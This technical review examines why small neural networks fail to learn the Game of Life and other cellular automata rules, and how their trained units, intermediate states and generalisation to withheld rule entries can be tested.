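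This table repeats the calculation at several widths, using Frankle and Carbin's figures for XOR. The last column gives the number of independent two-unit networks that would produce the observed success rate.

| Hidden units | Possible pairs of units | Runs that reached zero loss | Equivalent independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17.6% | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 55.3% | 4.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 76.8% | 7.5 |
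| 8 | 28 | 87.5% | 10.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 92.9% | 13.7 |

Every two extra units add about three chances. The benefit grows in proportion to the width, not the number of pairs, which rises much faster. So even in the task where Frankle and Carbin demonstrated winning tickets, counting possible subnetworks greatly overestimates how much width helps.

### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

A direct test for one step of the Game of Life would take little compute. An experimenter could train 64 triple-width networks and check each on all 512 patches. Each network has only 45 minimal subnetworks made of whole units, so the experimenter could skip pruning, reset every subnetwork to its initial weights, and train it alone on the same boards. That would be 2,880 training runs, each on a subnetwork with 25 weights.

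If the lottery ticket hypothesis explains the failures, most of the wide networks that succeeded should contain a winning subnetwork, meaning one that learns the rule alone, and most of those that failed should not. Finding winning subnetworks in the successful networks would not be enough, because each failed network also has 45 candidates and many might contain a winning one. If winning subnetworks were equally common in both groups, their presence would not explain the outcome.

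Two further experiments would test whether winning tickets cause networks to succeed. The experimenter could take a successful wide network, redraw the initial weights of only its winning subnetwork, and train the whole network again. If the winning ticket caused the success, this should make success less likely than redrawing an equal number of other weights would. The experimenter could also copy the initial weights of a successful minimal network into random wide networks. If a winning ticket works regardless of the other weights, nearly all of these networks should learn the rule.

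Frankle and Carbin's XOR experiment covers part of this programme. They showed that successful ten-unit networks usually contain a good pair of units, but they pruned only after training and did not look for equally good pairs in the networks that failed.

### Local minima and inactive units

Another possible explanation is that training stops at a bad local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although a much better setting exists elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that such minima exist even in very simple tasks. In their task, one ReLU network had to learn to copy another, so a perfect solution existed. Both networks summed the outputs of their units, without biases or adjustable output weights.

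When a network of 6 to 20 units learns to copy a network of the same size, the training loss has bad local minima, which were confirmed with exact computer arithmetic. Gradient descent was also run from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. Many runs got stuck when both networks had the same size, far fewer when the learning network had one extra unit, and none when it had two or more.

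Extra chances explain this poorly. A network with 20 units contains 190 subnetworks of 18 units, but any two of them share at least 16, so they are nearly the same draw. The additional units probably helped by giving training a way out of bad minima. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) gives a reason this is possible. A point where the gradient is zero in a narrow network still has zero gradient when a unit whose weights are all zero is added. But the new weights add directions in which training can move, and some of them may lead downhill.

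The theorem does not cover the minimal network for the Game of Life, which has only two 3×3 units. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima in networks with fewer than six units, but they fixed all the output weights at 1, while Springer and Kenyon's hand-set network subtracts one unit's output from the other's.

*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks whose output weights can have either sign, and distinguishes two reasons for failure. In one, the bend of a unit's ReLU function moves outside the range of the data, so the unit outputs 0 for every input or an ordinary weighted sum for every input. In the other, all units remain useful but settle in a bad combination. For example, with two units whose outputs have opposite signs, both units of the learning network can end up copying the same unit of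 the target network.

In a simplified mathematical version without biases, more starts ended in this trap when the two target units had similar weights. Springer and Kenyon's hand-set solution looks difficult to learn by that standard. Both units count live cells, their weight vectors are only about 17 degrees apart, and their outputs have opposite signs.

But a minimal ReLU network can also use the design of the trained sigmoid network in the blog post on the Game of Life, with one unit for too many live neighbours and one for too few live cells:

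h₁ = ReLU(n − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(3 − n − c)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

The final unit outputs sigmoid(20 − 40y). The two weight vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and both outputs have the same sign. Sandbrink and colleagues found no bad local minima in their simplified version for two units with the same output sign. If their analysis carries over to the Game of Life, random starts close to this solution should succeed more often than starts close to the other one.

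They also found that a higher learning rate for the output weights, or a lower one for the first-layer biases, made success more likely. Neither change adds weights, so both would be easy to try on minimal networks for the Game of Life.

Whether a network with one input and one hidden unit can learn provably depends on its random starting weights. Gadhikar and colleagues consider a network that computes a·ReLU(wx) from a single input x, where the correct a and w are both positive. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, training succeeds only if both weights start with the right sign, which happens in a quarter of random starts. To become positive, w would have to pass through 0, where the output is 0 for every input and both gradients vanish. They proved that no smooth reparameterization of the two weights removes this obstacle. When the unit has several inputs, training can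 correct a wrong sign of w but still not of a.

This result supports part of the lottery account. A favourable start is one with the right signs, and a network with more units is more likely to have a unit with them. Bad minima and inactive units can explain why unfavourable starts fail, so they are not necessarily alternatives to the lottery ticket hypothesis.

The lottery ticket hypothesis competes with other explanations of why width helps. If a wide network succeeds because it contains a winning ticket, which is a subnetwork with favorable initial weights, that subnetwork should also learn when trained alone from the same weights. If the wide network succeeds because its extra units provide a way out of bad minima, the subnetwork may get stuck without them. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* offers another explanation.

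For networks with one input and one output, this 2026 paper derives a lower bound on how much an extra unit raises the chance of starting close to a correct setting. Above a certain width, every added unit raises that chance, but the bound does not guarantee an improvement for networks as narrow as the minimal ones. One reason extra units help is that two units can replace one if both have its incoming weights and their outgoing weights add up to its outgoing weight. A wider network therefore has many more correct settings, and these can involve all of its units together.

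### A poorly matched activation function

Ahmed and Davis reject the idea that learning the Game of Life requires scale. In their view, the lottery ticket hypothesis treats learning as a search in which a larger network has an advantage because it contains more candidates. They argue that a network suited to the rule should not need this advantage. They succeeded in training minimal-width networks with other activation functions, which shows that neither the rule nor the small number of units makes learning difficult in itself.

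The lottery ticket hypothesis is compatible with the results if the activation function changes the odds, so that nearly every initialization is a winning ticket with SiLU and very few are with ReLU. But it doesn't explain why the two functions differ so much. The main explanation is then the mismatch between ReLU and a rule whose output rises and falls.

Ahmed and Davis also plotted how the weights moved during training along the two directions in which they varied most. The ReLU networks seemed to move down either side of a ridge, away from a small area of solutions. Networks with learned polynomial activations spread out towards a broad front of good solutions. Ahmed and Davis suggest that the small area might be where winning tickets lie. A two-dimensional plot of 25 weights can mislead, but if this reading is right, the activation function explains why winning tickets are rare in minimal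 ReLU networks.

### Solutions that training cannot reach

In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe's parity networks learned only when training started from a known solution with little random noise added. That solution is a tree of XOR calculations in which each layer combines neighbouring pairs of values from the layer before, so the number of units grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Results were similar for 16 to 128 inputs, even with 100,000 training updates of 1,000 examples each.

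Nye and Saxe then made the task easier by allowing only the connections that the correct solution uses. The networks tolerated more noise but still failed when trained from typical random weights. In lottery ticket terms, they had the right subnetwork but not the right initial values. This agrees with Frankle and Carbin's control runs, in which the pruned subnetworks did worse when trained from new random weights.

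Their other task was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. A single layer can compute it with n² connections for n inputs, while the fast Fourier transform needs only about n log n, spread over several layers. The network had no activation functions, so Nye and Saxe could calculate the exact gradient for all possible inputs, and a lack of training data could not cause a failure. They also added a penalty that favoured small weights. Training found the efficient solution only when the network started near it, and otherwise led to solutions that used many more connections.

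These results are compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis, because they show that good initial weights can be rare. But they do not support its explanation of why wider networks do better, since Nye and Saxe did not test the effect of width. Their method would be useful for the Game of Life, where two different exact solutions are known for the minimal ReLU network. Adding increasing amounts of noise to each solution and then training would show which one the network can return to from farther away.

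### Width for training and width for representation

A network may need many units to represent a function, or it may need them only to learn it. Most rule tables for a 3×3 patch cannot be represented with 25 weights, whatever their initial values, but the Game of Life can. The extra width in Springer and Kenyon's one-step experiments therefore helped only with training.

Springer and Kenyon suggest making networks larger so they can learn complex problems with gradient methods. But changing the activation function can have the same effect, so width is one remedy for difficult training and not a general requirement.

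The opposite can also happen. Training reaches a correct but wasteful solution for the Fourier transform more easily than an efficient one. A triple-width network for the Game of Life might likewise spread neighbour counting over all six of its 3×3 units. Removing four would then destroy a correct solution, even if two units could represent the rule.

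## What the units of trained convolutional networks compute

A network that gives the right next state for all 512 patches may count neighbours, work from a list of patches or do something in between. We have to look at its units to find out which. This is easy in principle for one-step networks, because every unit, however deep, is a function of the same nine cells, so its outputs on the 512 patches describe it completely. But most studies of the Game of Life report only success rates, and the largest study of trained units, by Gilpin, is about randomly chosen rules.

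### 2,560 networks for random rules

Gilpin's networks have one layer of 3×3 units and eleven layers of 1×1 units, with 100 ReLU units in each layer. The prediction is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. Each network has about 112,000 weights, while the rule table has 512 entries. Gilpin trained each network on 500 random boards of 10×10 cells at a density of 0.5, which makes all 512 possible 3×3 patches equally likely.

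To get rules of varying complexity, Gilpin started with the table in which every next state is 0 and changed randomly chosen entries to 1, one at a time, until all 512 were 1. Five such series gave 2,560 rules, and Gilpin trained a separate network on each.

Training continued until the rounded predictions were right for every cell of 100 new boards, so perfect accuracy was a condition for stopping rather than a finding. Gilpin found that training reached this point for every rule. The 100 boards contain 10,000 patches, so the chance that any of the 512 possible patches was missing is about two in a million. Networks with twice the depth and width gave nearly the same results, as did networks trained with plain gradient descent and a different loss.

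In narrow networks, by contrast, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly when the network learned another part of the rule table. Some networks never learned the whole table, and those that did had no common internal pattern. Gilpin compares this behavior to a random search.

Gilpin used eleven 1×1 layers in these experiments so that he could compare many layers with one another, and the failures he reports come from a lack of width. Ahmed and Davis instead describe the experiments as showing that networks need eleven 1×1 layers to learn such rules consistently.

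### On/off patterns and their entropy

Gilpin wanted to know whether the networks match whole patches or pick out shared features such as neighbour counts. His measurement works like this:

1. Feed the trained network each of the 512 patches.
2. For every unit, write 1 if its output is above 0 and 0 if it isn't. A layer of 100 units then has an on/off pattern of 100 digits for each patch.
3. Find the share pₖ of patches that produce each pattern k, and calculate the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

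The entropy of the layer is log₂ 512 = 9 bits if every patch has its own pattern and 0 if all patches share one. The entropy falls as the layer gives different patches the same pattern.

The hand-built network for Rule 110 is small enough to work through. Its three units compute ReLU(C + R), ReLU(C + R − 1) and ReLU(L + C + R − 2), and the eight neighbourhoods produce four patterns:

| Neighbourhoods | On/off pattern | Share |
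|---|---|---|
| 111 | 111 | 1/8 |
| 011 | 110 | 1/8 |
| 110, 101, 010, 001 | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100, 000 | 000 | 1/4 |

The entropy is 3/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 + 2/4 = 1.75 bits, compared with 3 bits for the eight neighbourhoods. The output is 1 for five neighbourhoods and 0 for three, so its entropy is 0.95 bits. This network therefore merges neighbourhoods in two stages.

Gilpin also measures the complexity of a rule, by applying it once to a random board and calculating the entropy of the patches on the resulting board. For Rule 110, the three cells of a resulting neighbourhood depend on five cells of the original row. Of the 32 ways to fill those five cells, nine lead to 111 but only one leads to 010. The entropy over all eight possible neighbourhoods is 2.79 bits, out of a maximum of 3. For rules on 3×3 patches, this rule entropy ranges from 0, when every entry of the table is the same, to about 9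 bits for random tables with equal numbers of zeros and ones.

On/off patterns leave out the size of each output, which can matter in a small network. In Springer and Kenyon's hand-built network, a live cell with three live neighbours has the same pattern as an overcrowded cell, although the first survives and the second dies. Gilpin found that in his wide networks, any two patches with different exact outputs also had different on/off patterns.

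### How the layers merge patches

Each network as a whole distinguished all 512 patches, even for the simplest rules, which a network could compute with all its weights at zero. A layer of 100 random units usually does the same, so this is not a sign of learning. If the biases start at 0, about 999 of 1,000 random starts give every patch its own on/off pattern. Gilpin explains that training with gradients never removes these distinctions from the early layers. The entropy of the whole network did fall when he penalised large weights or used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

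The entropy of individual layers stayed near 9 bits in the early layers and declined towards the end of the network. Gilpin compared this decline with his two constructions for arbitrary rules. Template matching in every layer would keep the entropy at 9 bits, while a search that merges patches in pairs would lower it by one bit per layer. Networks trained on low-entropy rules were closer to the search, and those trained on high-entropy rules were closer to template matching.

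This trend is clear by eye only in the last layer, because the early layers varied a lot between networks trained on similar rules. But Gilpin found a correlation between rule entropy and layer entropy at every depth, which was stronger in later layers. He attributes this to the way corrections travel backwards through a network. During training, the entropy of the last layer rises until it levels off, and the earlier layers follow in turn.

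Gilpin also looked for units that specialise. He subtracted the entropy of each layer from the sum of its units' entropies. Each unit has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the sum can approach 100 bits, while the layer's entropy cannot exceed 9 bits. The difference is large in early layers. It is smaller in later layers, which Gilpin takes as a sign that their units respond to features shared by many patches, such as the state of one neighbour. But units that stay off for nearly all patches would also reduce the difference, and he reports that fewer units are active as training proceeds.

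### Why merging patches is not counting neighbours

A network can't simplify a random rule table by counting neighbours. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its 512 entries, so for nearly all tables, listing the entries is about the shortest description possible. A network that stays close to a lookup table has therefore found the right kind of solution for a random rule. Tables with few ones or few zeros have shorter descriptions, so it makes sense that networks merge more patches for them. This doesn't settle whether a network would discover the neighbour count in a rule that depends on it.

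The entropies could not answer that question even for networks trained on the Game of Life. They depend on how many patches a layer merges, and not on which ones. These are the values for four layers that might occur in a Game of Life network:

| What the on/off patterns distinguish | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All 512 patches | 9 bits |
| The 18 situations | 3.54 bits |
| Each of the 140 patches that give a live cell, with all others merged | 2.80 bits |
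| Only the next state | 0.85 bits |

A layer of 140 templates has lower entropy than a layer that preserves only the neighbour count, so a lookup table can look more selective than counting by this measure. A layer with an entropy of exactly 3.54 bits might also have merged the patches into 18 groups that are the right sizes but unrelated to the neighbour count.

Rule entropy has a similar limitation. It depends largely on the share of ones in the table, so it cannot exceed 7.6 bits for any rule with 140 live entries, whether Conway's or a random one. The odd-or-even rule on nine cells has a one-line description, but its rule entropy is 9 bits, the highest possible value. Rule entropy is a reasonable measure of complexity among random tables, but it would be misleading for the orderly rules that people find interesting.

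### Tests for single units

To test whether a unit counts neighbours, we can list its output for all 512 patches and group the outputs by situation. If the output is constant within each of the 18 situations, the unit depends only on the centre cell's state and the number of live neighbours. We can then plot the output against the number of live neighbours to see whether it rises steadily, like a count, or switches on at a threshold.

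For a 3×3 unit, the weights alone are enough. Let w₁ to w₈ be the neighbour weights, w̄ their average and w₉ the centre weight. Over all 512 patches, the share of the variance in the unit's weighted sum that comes from differences within situations is

Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² / (Σwᵢ² + w₉²),

where both sums run over the eight neighbours. This share is 0 for a unit with equal neighbour weights and averages 7/9, or 78 percent, for a unit with random ones.

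Swapping neighbours shows where a unit departs from counting. We can swap each cell in the ring of eight neighbours with the next and check whether the unit's output changes on any patch. If seven such swaps change nothing, no rearrangement of the neighbours will, because combining these swaps can produce every order. Rotating and reflecting the patch is a weaker test, because a unit that counts only the four diagonal neighbours would pass it.

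These tests describe a unit but don't show whether the network's predictions depend on it. To find out, we can set the unit's output to 0 and check all 512 predictions again. In Springer and Kenyon's hand-built network, removing h₁, the unit that detects overcrowding, makes the network predict that every cell with four or more live neighbours will be alive, which makes 326 predictions wrong. Removing h₂ makes it predict that every cell will be dead, which makes 140 wrong.

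Removing units one at a time can give misleading results in wide networks. Suppose the hand-built network had two copies of h₁, each with an outgoing weight of −5 instead of −10. Removing either copy would change no prediction, because −5 is enough to keep overcrowded cells dead. Removing both would cause the same 326 errors as before. An experimenter who did only single removals would conclude that neither copy mattered.

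Similar tests exist for networks with too many possible inputs to list. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) studies a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The paper fits decision trees that predict a unit's output from features of the board, then turns the branches with high outputs into logical conditions. This approximation is unnecessary in the Game of Life, where the complete list of inputs has only 512 entries.

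### Trained filters that people have inspected

Few people have published such tests on trained Game of Life networks. Springer and Kenyon did not inspect their successful ones, and the plots of weights by Ahmed and Davis follow whole networks rather than single units. Michalski and colleagues compared learned kernels with expected ones, but their networks were much larger than minimal. The best-documented case is in the blog post *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life*, which prints all 23 weights of a trained network with two 3×3 sigmoid units and a sigmoid output:

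| | Neighbour weights | Centre weight | Bias | Weight in the output unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcrowding unit | 4.2058 to 4.2075 | 0.2082 | −15.24 | −15.18 |
| Underpopulation unit | −3.6498 to −3.6481 | −3.4376 | 8.60 | −14.14 |

Both units compute counts, since differences within situations account for only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the variance in each unit's sum. With the output unit's bias of 6.78, the network outputs at least 0.98 for every patch that should give a live cell and less than 0.02 for all others.

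The network could predict correctly with less equal weights. One neighbour weight of the overcrowding unit could be 0.1 larger, about 60 times the actual spread, without changing any prediction. The training data probably helped make the weights equal. The network trained on all 512 patches equally often, and swapping any two neighbour positions leaves this set unchanged, so the data contain no difference between neighbours for the network to learn.

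The blog post also describes networks that learned to count neighbours but still failed to learn the rule. With the Adam optimiser, the neighbour weights became nearly equal within about 100 epochs, but training often got stuck. The author suspects that the two units usually failed to take on different roles. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reliably succeeded within 200 epochs. In the run whose weights the post prints, which used gradient descent with momentum, accuracy jumped when the underpopulation unit's neighbour weights settled on a common value.

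A network with only two 3×3 units is too small to store a list of 140 patches, so training favours something like a count. Wide networks are less constrained, and the evidence on them is much weaker. *Learning Game of Life with a Convolutional Neural Network*, a web article by Daniel Rapp, shows the 20 filters of a network trained on a couple of million examples but does not analyse them. The network predicts a glider correctly for two steps and then gets one cell wrong, so its filters do not implement the rule exactly.

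### Rules learned as logic circuits

Weighted sums are hard to interpret, and a circuit of logic gates might be easier. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train such circuits with gradients, and Miotti and colleagues applied this method to cellular automata.

Each gate has two inputs, and the wiring stays fixed. Training chooses which of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs the gate computes. Logical functions take and return only 0 or 1, so training replaces them with smooth versions that accept any inputs a and b between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. During training, a gate outputs the average of all 16 functions, weighted by probabilities that training adjusts. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and OR gives 0.98, so a gate that assigns each a probability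 of 0.5 outputs 0.85. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable function, and the circuit works with zeros and ones.

For the Game of Life, 16 small groups of gates combine the centre cell with its neighbours, and a 23-layer circuit then computes the next state from their outputs and the cell's current state. After training to minimise the sum of squared errors, the finished circuit has 3,199 gates, of which 336 do more than pass on one of their inputs.

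The rule can be built from 26 logic gates. A full adder adds three binary digits with five gates, and a half adder adds two with two gates. Two full adders and a half adder add up the eight neighbours in groups of three, three and two, and another full adder adds the last binary digits of the three results. This gives the last binary digit of the neighbour count, u, and four carries, each worth 2. The cell is alive at the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, which makes exactly one carry 1, and at least one of u and the cell's current state is 1. The adders take 17 gates, the test for exactly one carry takes seven, and combining that test with u and the cell's state takes two.

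The trained circuit has about 13 times as many active gates, though some may do nothing useful. In another experiment, Miotti and colleagues trained a circuit to grow a checkerboard pattern. It had 22 active gates, but five were enough after they removed those with no connection to the output. They describe no such reduction for the Game of Life circuit.

Anyone can follow the trained circuit gate by gate, but the diagram that Miotti and colleagues print does not identify any parts that count live cells. In the 26-gate circuit, every wire has a meaning, such as "the last digit of the count". To look for similar wires in the trained circuit, we could list each gate's output for all 512 patches. We would also need to test groups of gates together, because each gate outputs only 0 or 1 and a count would have to be spread over several of them.

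Software for simplifying circuits could remove many of the 336 gates without changing the table. But it might produce the 26-gate circuit, or something like it, from any correct circuit. The simplified circuit would then explain the Game of Life but not how the trained circuit computes it.

### Whether a two-step network computes the board in between

Elser points out that a network can predict the board two steps ahead perfectly without containing the one-step rule, because nothing makes its stages use the same weights. Springer and Kenyon count such a network as having learned the underlying rule, and it seems natural for its middle layer to hold the board after one step.

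If a network predicts correctly, two starting boards with different final boards must produce different activations in the middle layer, but boards with the same final board need not. For example, three live cells in a diagonal line leave a single live cell after one step and nothing after two. An empty board also ends up empty, so a network could in principle ignore the single cell in its middle layer. A convolutional network can hardly do this, because its first stage sees only a 3×3 patch, and whether the cell will matter depends on cells further out. The one-step board is therefore the obvious thing for the first stage to pass on, though this argument doesn't prove that it does so.

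The middle layer can also hold a board other than the true one-step board. Under the elementary Rule 170, every cell copies its right neighbour, while under Rule 85 it takes the opposite state. The two rules' boards differ in every cell after one step, but after two steps the reversals cancel and the boards are always the same. Even a network that applies the same rule twice and passes on only zeros and ones could therefore compute the wrong board in between. This example does not show whether the Game of Life also shares its two-step results with another rule.

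A wide enough network could also leave all the computation to the second stage. Nine units in the first stage would copy the nine cells of the patch. The 3×3 window of the second stage would then cover a 5×5 patch of the original board, and template units could store a table of the answers. This would take millions of units, while Springer and Kenyon's widest networks had 48 units with a 3×3 window per stage. Those networks could not store the whole table, but they could combine partial results in other ways.

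The one-step board must be correct if both stages use the same rule, only zeros and ones pass between them, and only one rule fits the data. Elser's constraint method imposes the first two conditions, so the states it finds between the given boards are correct when only one rule fits the data. The network that Bibin and Dereventsov run twice meets only the first condition, because the numbers it passes between stages don't have to be 0 or 1.

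For other networks, we can test the middle layer. The first stage depends only on the 3×3 patch, so running it on all 512 possible patches gives every combination of outputs it can produce. If a threshold on one weighted sum of its outputs separates the 140 patches that give a live cell from the other 372, the middle layer contains the board after one step in a form that is easy to read.

Such a readout is a simple case of a probe, a small model trained to recover some quantity from a network's internal activations. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that the success of a low-capacity probe is evidence that the quantity is present in an easily accessible form. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) uses linear probes to look for a cell's neighbourhood at each stage of a transformer. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the Game of Life update itself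 from copies of the nine cells. Even a linear probe should be compared with one trained on an untrained network, since a wide layer of random units may already make the answer readable. Recovering the neighbour count with a linear probe is not evidence that the network computed it, because the count is a weighted sum of the input.

A successful probe doesn't show that the second stage uses the one-step board. To test whether it does, we could replace the numbers at one position of the middle layer with those from a patch that has the opposite outcome, then check whether the final board changes exactly as the one-step rule predicts. If it does for all 512 ways of setting a 3×3 patch in the middle layer, the second stage computes the rule from the one-step board.

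*Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) provides evidence from trained networks. Its networks had to predict only the final board, and the last part of each network, a decoder, turned internal numbers into a board. Applying this decoder to earlier stages gave a picture of the boards in between. Fifteen networks trained on three steps of the game came to represent these boards in order:

| Board | Training steps by which it reached 98 percent accuracy before the final board |
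|---|---|
| After one step | 5,533 |
| After two steps | 2,773 |

The researchers believe that the networks learned the earlier boards first because they needed them to predict the final one. That is plausible, but the networks may also have learned them first because they are easier to compute. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) suggests that transformers struggle to predict more than two steps ahead because they fail to form intermediate states, and the same failure might explain why some other networks cannot look far ahead. The decoded boards show that these networks go through something close to the real sequence, but an accuracy of 98 percent still leaves one cell in fifty wrong, so the boards do not show that each stage computes the exact rule.

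## Predicting neighbourhoods that are missing from the training data

A network trained on every neighbourhood can get the whole rule table right without finding any regularity in it. Testing a network on neighbourhoods missing from its training data is therefore more informative about whether it has found one. Gilpin argued, however, that no network can be expected to pass this test for an arbitrary rule, because it can learn such a rule only if its training data contain every entry in the table.

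The entries of an arbitrary table are independent. If 511 of the 512 entries are known, two complete tables remain, one for each value of the last entry, and both fit the data equally well. *Spatial Induction Heads* proves more generally that when the entries are independent, the best prediction for a neighbourhood that has not occurred gives every state the same probability.

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tests whether networks can infer an unfamiliar rule from eight observed frames and predict the next eight. In a third of the randomly generated sequences, the next eight frames depend on a situation that does not appear in the first eight. A network with hand-set detectors completed only about 40 percent of these sequences, but all of the others. Guessing the outcome of each missing situation by coin toss would complete about 42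 percent.

### Rules with a short description

In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of live neighbours. A network that counts neighbours can therefore predict the outcome for most missing neighbourhoods from others with the same centre state and count, which a network that learns a separate template for each neighbourhood cannot do.

If a patch has zero or eight live neighbours, no other patch has the same neighbour count and centre state. There are four such patches, since the centre can be live or dead. If one is missing from the training data, counting neighbours is not enough to predict its outcome, because the network has no matching example to learn from. A network that compares the count with a lower and an upper limit would still be right, because zero and eight are both well outside the range in which cells live.

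Guo and Liu tested whether networks can learn a regularity that lets them fill such gaps. They used rules in which a live cell and a dead cell with the same number of live neighbours always have opposite outcomes if that number is three or four. When a sequence lacked one of these two cases, the network could work out its outcome from the other. A convolutional network did this in 98.8 percent of test sequences. A tenth of each of its training batches consisted of sequences with such a gap.

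### Why a small network is better evidence

A minimal network that gets all 512 patches right must have used some regularity in the rule, because it cannot store an arbitrary table. The number of weights alone does not prove that it cannot, since a weight can take infinitely many values, but we can put an upper bound on the number of tables that Springer and Kenyon's 25-weight network can represent.

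Rescaling each 3×3 unit turns its outgoing weight into 1 or −1 without changing any prediction, and the remaining biases and weights merge into one threshold. This leaves 21 numbers and a few choices of sign. For each choice of signs, a prediction can change only when one of 2,561 weighted sums of these numbers crosses zero. The sums therefore divide the possible settings of the 21 numbers into at most about 10⁵⁰ regions, and all settings within a region give the same table. Across all choices of sign, the network can represent fewer than 10⁵¹ of the 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ possible tables.

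The chance that this network can represent a random table is therefore less than 1 in 10¹⁰³. Gilpin's networks, with about 112,000 weights, routinely learned random tables, so their perfect accuracy on a rule is no evidence that they learned a short description of it.

Even a minimal network can fill a gap wrongly, though. Let t be the number of live cells in the top row of the patch, and change the hand-built network to

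h₁ = ReLU(n − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(n + c − 0.1t − 2.75)

y = ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁),

with a final unit that outputs sigmoid(1000y − 25). This network is right on 511 patches. Its only mistake is a dead cell whose three live neighbours fill the top row. There h₂ is 0, because 3 − 0.3 − 2.75 is negative, while in every situation that should give a live cell, all other patches make y at least 0.05. If that one patch were missing from the training data, perfect training accuracy could not distinguish this network from a correct one. Success at minimal width is strong evidence of a compressed rule, but only a test on withheld patches shows whether it is the right one.

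### How a later step reveals a missing entry

Training data can also determine an entry indirectly. Suppose we train on Rule 150, the odd-or-even rule for three cells, but never show the outcome of 111, which we call v. The visible entries turn the row 01110, with dead cells on both sides, into 10v01 after one step. The middle cell now has the neighbourhood 0v0. If v is 0, this is 000 and leads to 0, and if v is 1, it is 010 and leads to 1. Both entries are visible, so the middle cell after two steps equals v.

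| Time | Row if v = 1 | Row if v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| After one step | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| After two steps | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

Only two rule tables, Rule 150 and Rule 22, fit the seven visible entries. The last rows they produce differ in three cells, and any one of those cells is enough to determine v, the missing eighth entry. The second step rules out Rule 22.

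For some rules, a network cannot infer the missing outcome from the rest of the data. Under Rule 128, only the neighbourhood 111 leads to 1. If we withhold that outcome wherever it occurs, all visible outcomes are 0, and a network that always outputs 0 fits them perfectly for any number of steps.

Gradient training can use the later step if each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose a network gives state 1 a probability of p for the neighbourhood 111, then takes p as input at the next step, treating it as a mixture of 0 and 1. Its prediction for the middle cell after two steps is then also p. The correct state is 1, so the cross-entropy loss is −log p, and training raises p. If the network trains only on single steps, p never enters the loss.

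A lookup table with eight adjustable numbers could recover the missing entry in this way. Success in such an experiment therefore shows that training used the later steps, not that the network found a short description of the rule.

### Gray's experiments with withheld entries

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested this on small two-layer transformers, networks in which each position gathers information from the others through learned attention weights. The transformers received rows of 101 cells and predicted four steps, passing their unrounded probabilities from each step to the next. At every step, the loss left out cells with a withheld neighbourhood.

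Gray chose Rule 150 because similarity is misleading there. Changing any one cell of a neighbourhood reverses the outcome. For the withheld entry 111, whose correct outcome is 1, the visible entries are:

| Cells that differ from 111 | Neighbourhoods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| 2 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

Suppose a predictor lets these seven entries vote, with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0 for one, two and three differing cells. The votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 come to

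3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃,

which is never positive. The predictor is therefore wrong or undecided. The same holds for each of the other seven entries.

The proof extends to odd-or-even rules on n cells if an entry with d differing cells has weight rᵈ, with r between 0 and 1. The total weight of the correct votes minus that of the wrong ones is then (1 − r)ⁿ − 1, which is always negative. Decision trees also get the withheld entry wrong. A tree groups neighbourhoods by fixing some of the cells, and every group with at least one free cell has equally many outcomes of each kind, so removing the withheld entry leaves a majority for the wrong answer.

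These predictors use only the outcomes of single steps, while the transformer's training data include later steps that determine the answer. Gray also gave the starting row and the visible outcomes of all four steps to a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which was right on 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the withheld cases. But a random forest does not apply one rule repeatedly, so it cannot trace an error at the second step back to the first. A lookup table that takes its own predictions as input for the next step would be a fairer comparison.

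| Rule and training | Entries withheld | Average accuracy on them | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, 50 epochs | 1 of 8 | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, 220 epochs | 1 of 8 | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D, unrounded predictions passed on | 8 of 32 | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, rounded predictions passed on | 8 of 32 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, single steps only | 8 of 32 | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

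The two results for Rule 150 cover different entries. In the short runs, Gray withheld each of the eight entries in turn, and the networks only ever recovered two of them. The longer runs covered the other six, so success on those six rose from 0 of 60 to 47 of 60.

For this rule, a run counted as a success if it was right on at least 70 percent of the withheld cases. The 47 successful runs averaged at most 91 percent, and the best reached 100. On exact inputs, a function of three cells would score either 0 or 100 percent on a single entry. A transformer can score in between because it receives the whole row and can give the same neighbourhood different answers in different places.

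The failures occurred because training did not find an answer that the data already determined, which can also happen with minimal convolutional networks. Gray treated the outcome at each withheld position as a separate unknown and derived the equations that the visible cells impose. With one step, there were 12.5 unknowns on average and no equations. With two steps, there were 31.4 equations, which determined every unknown.

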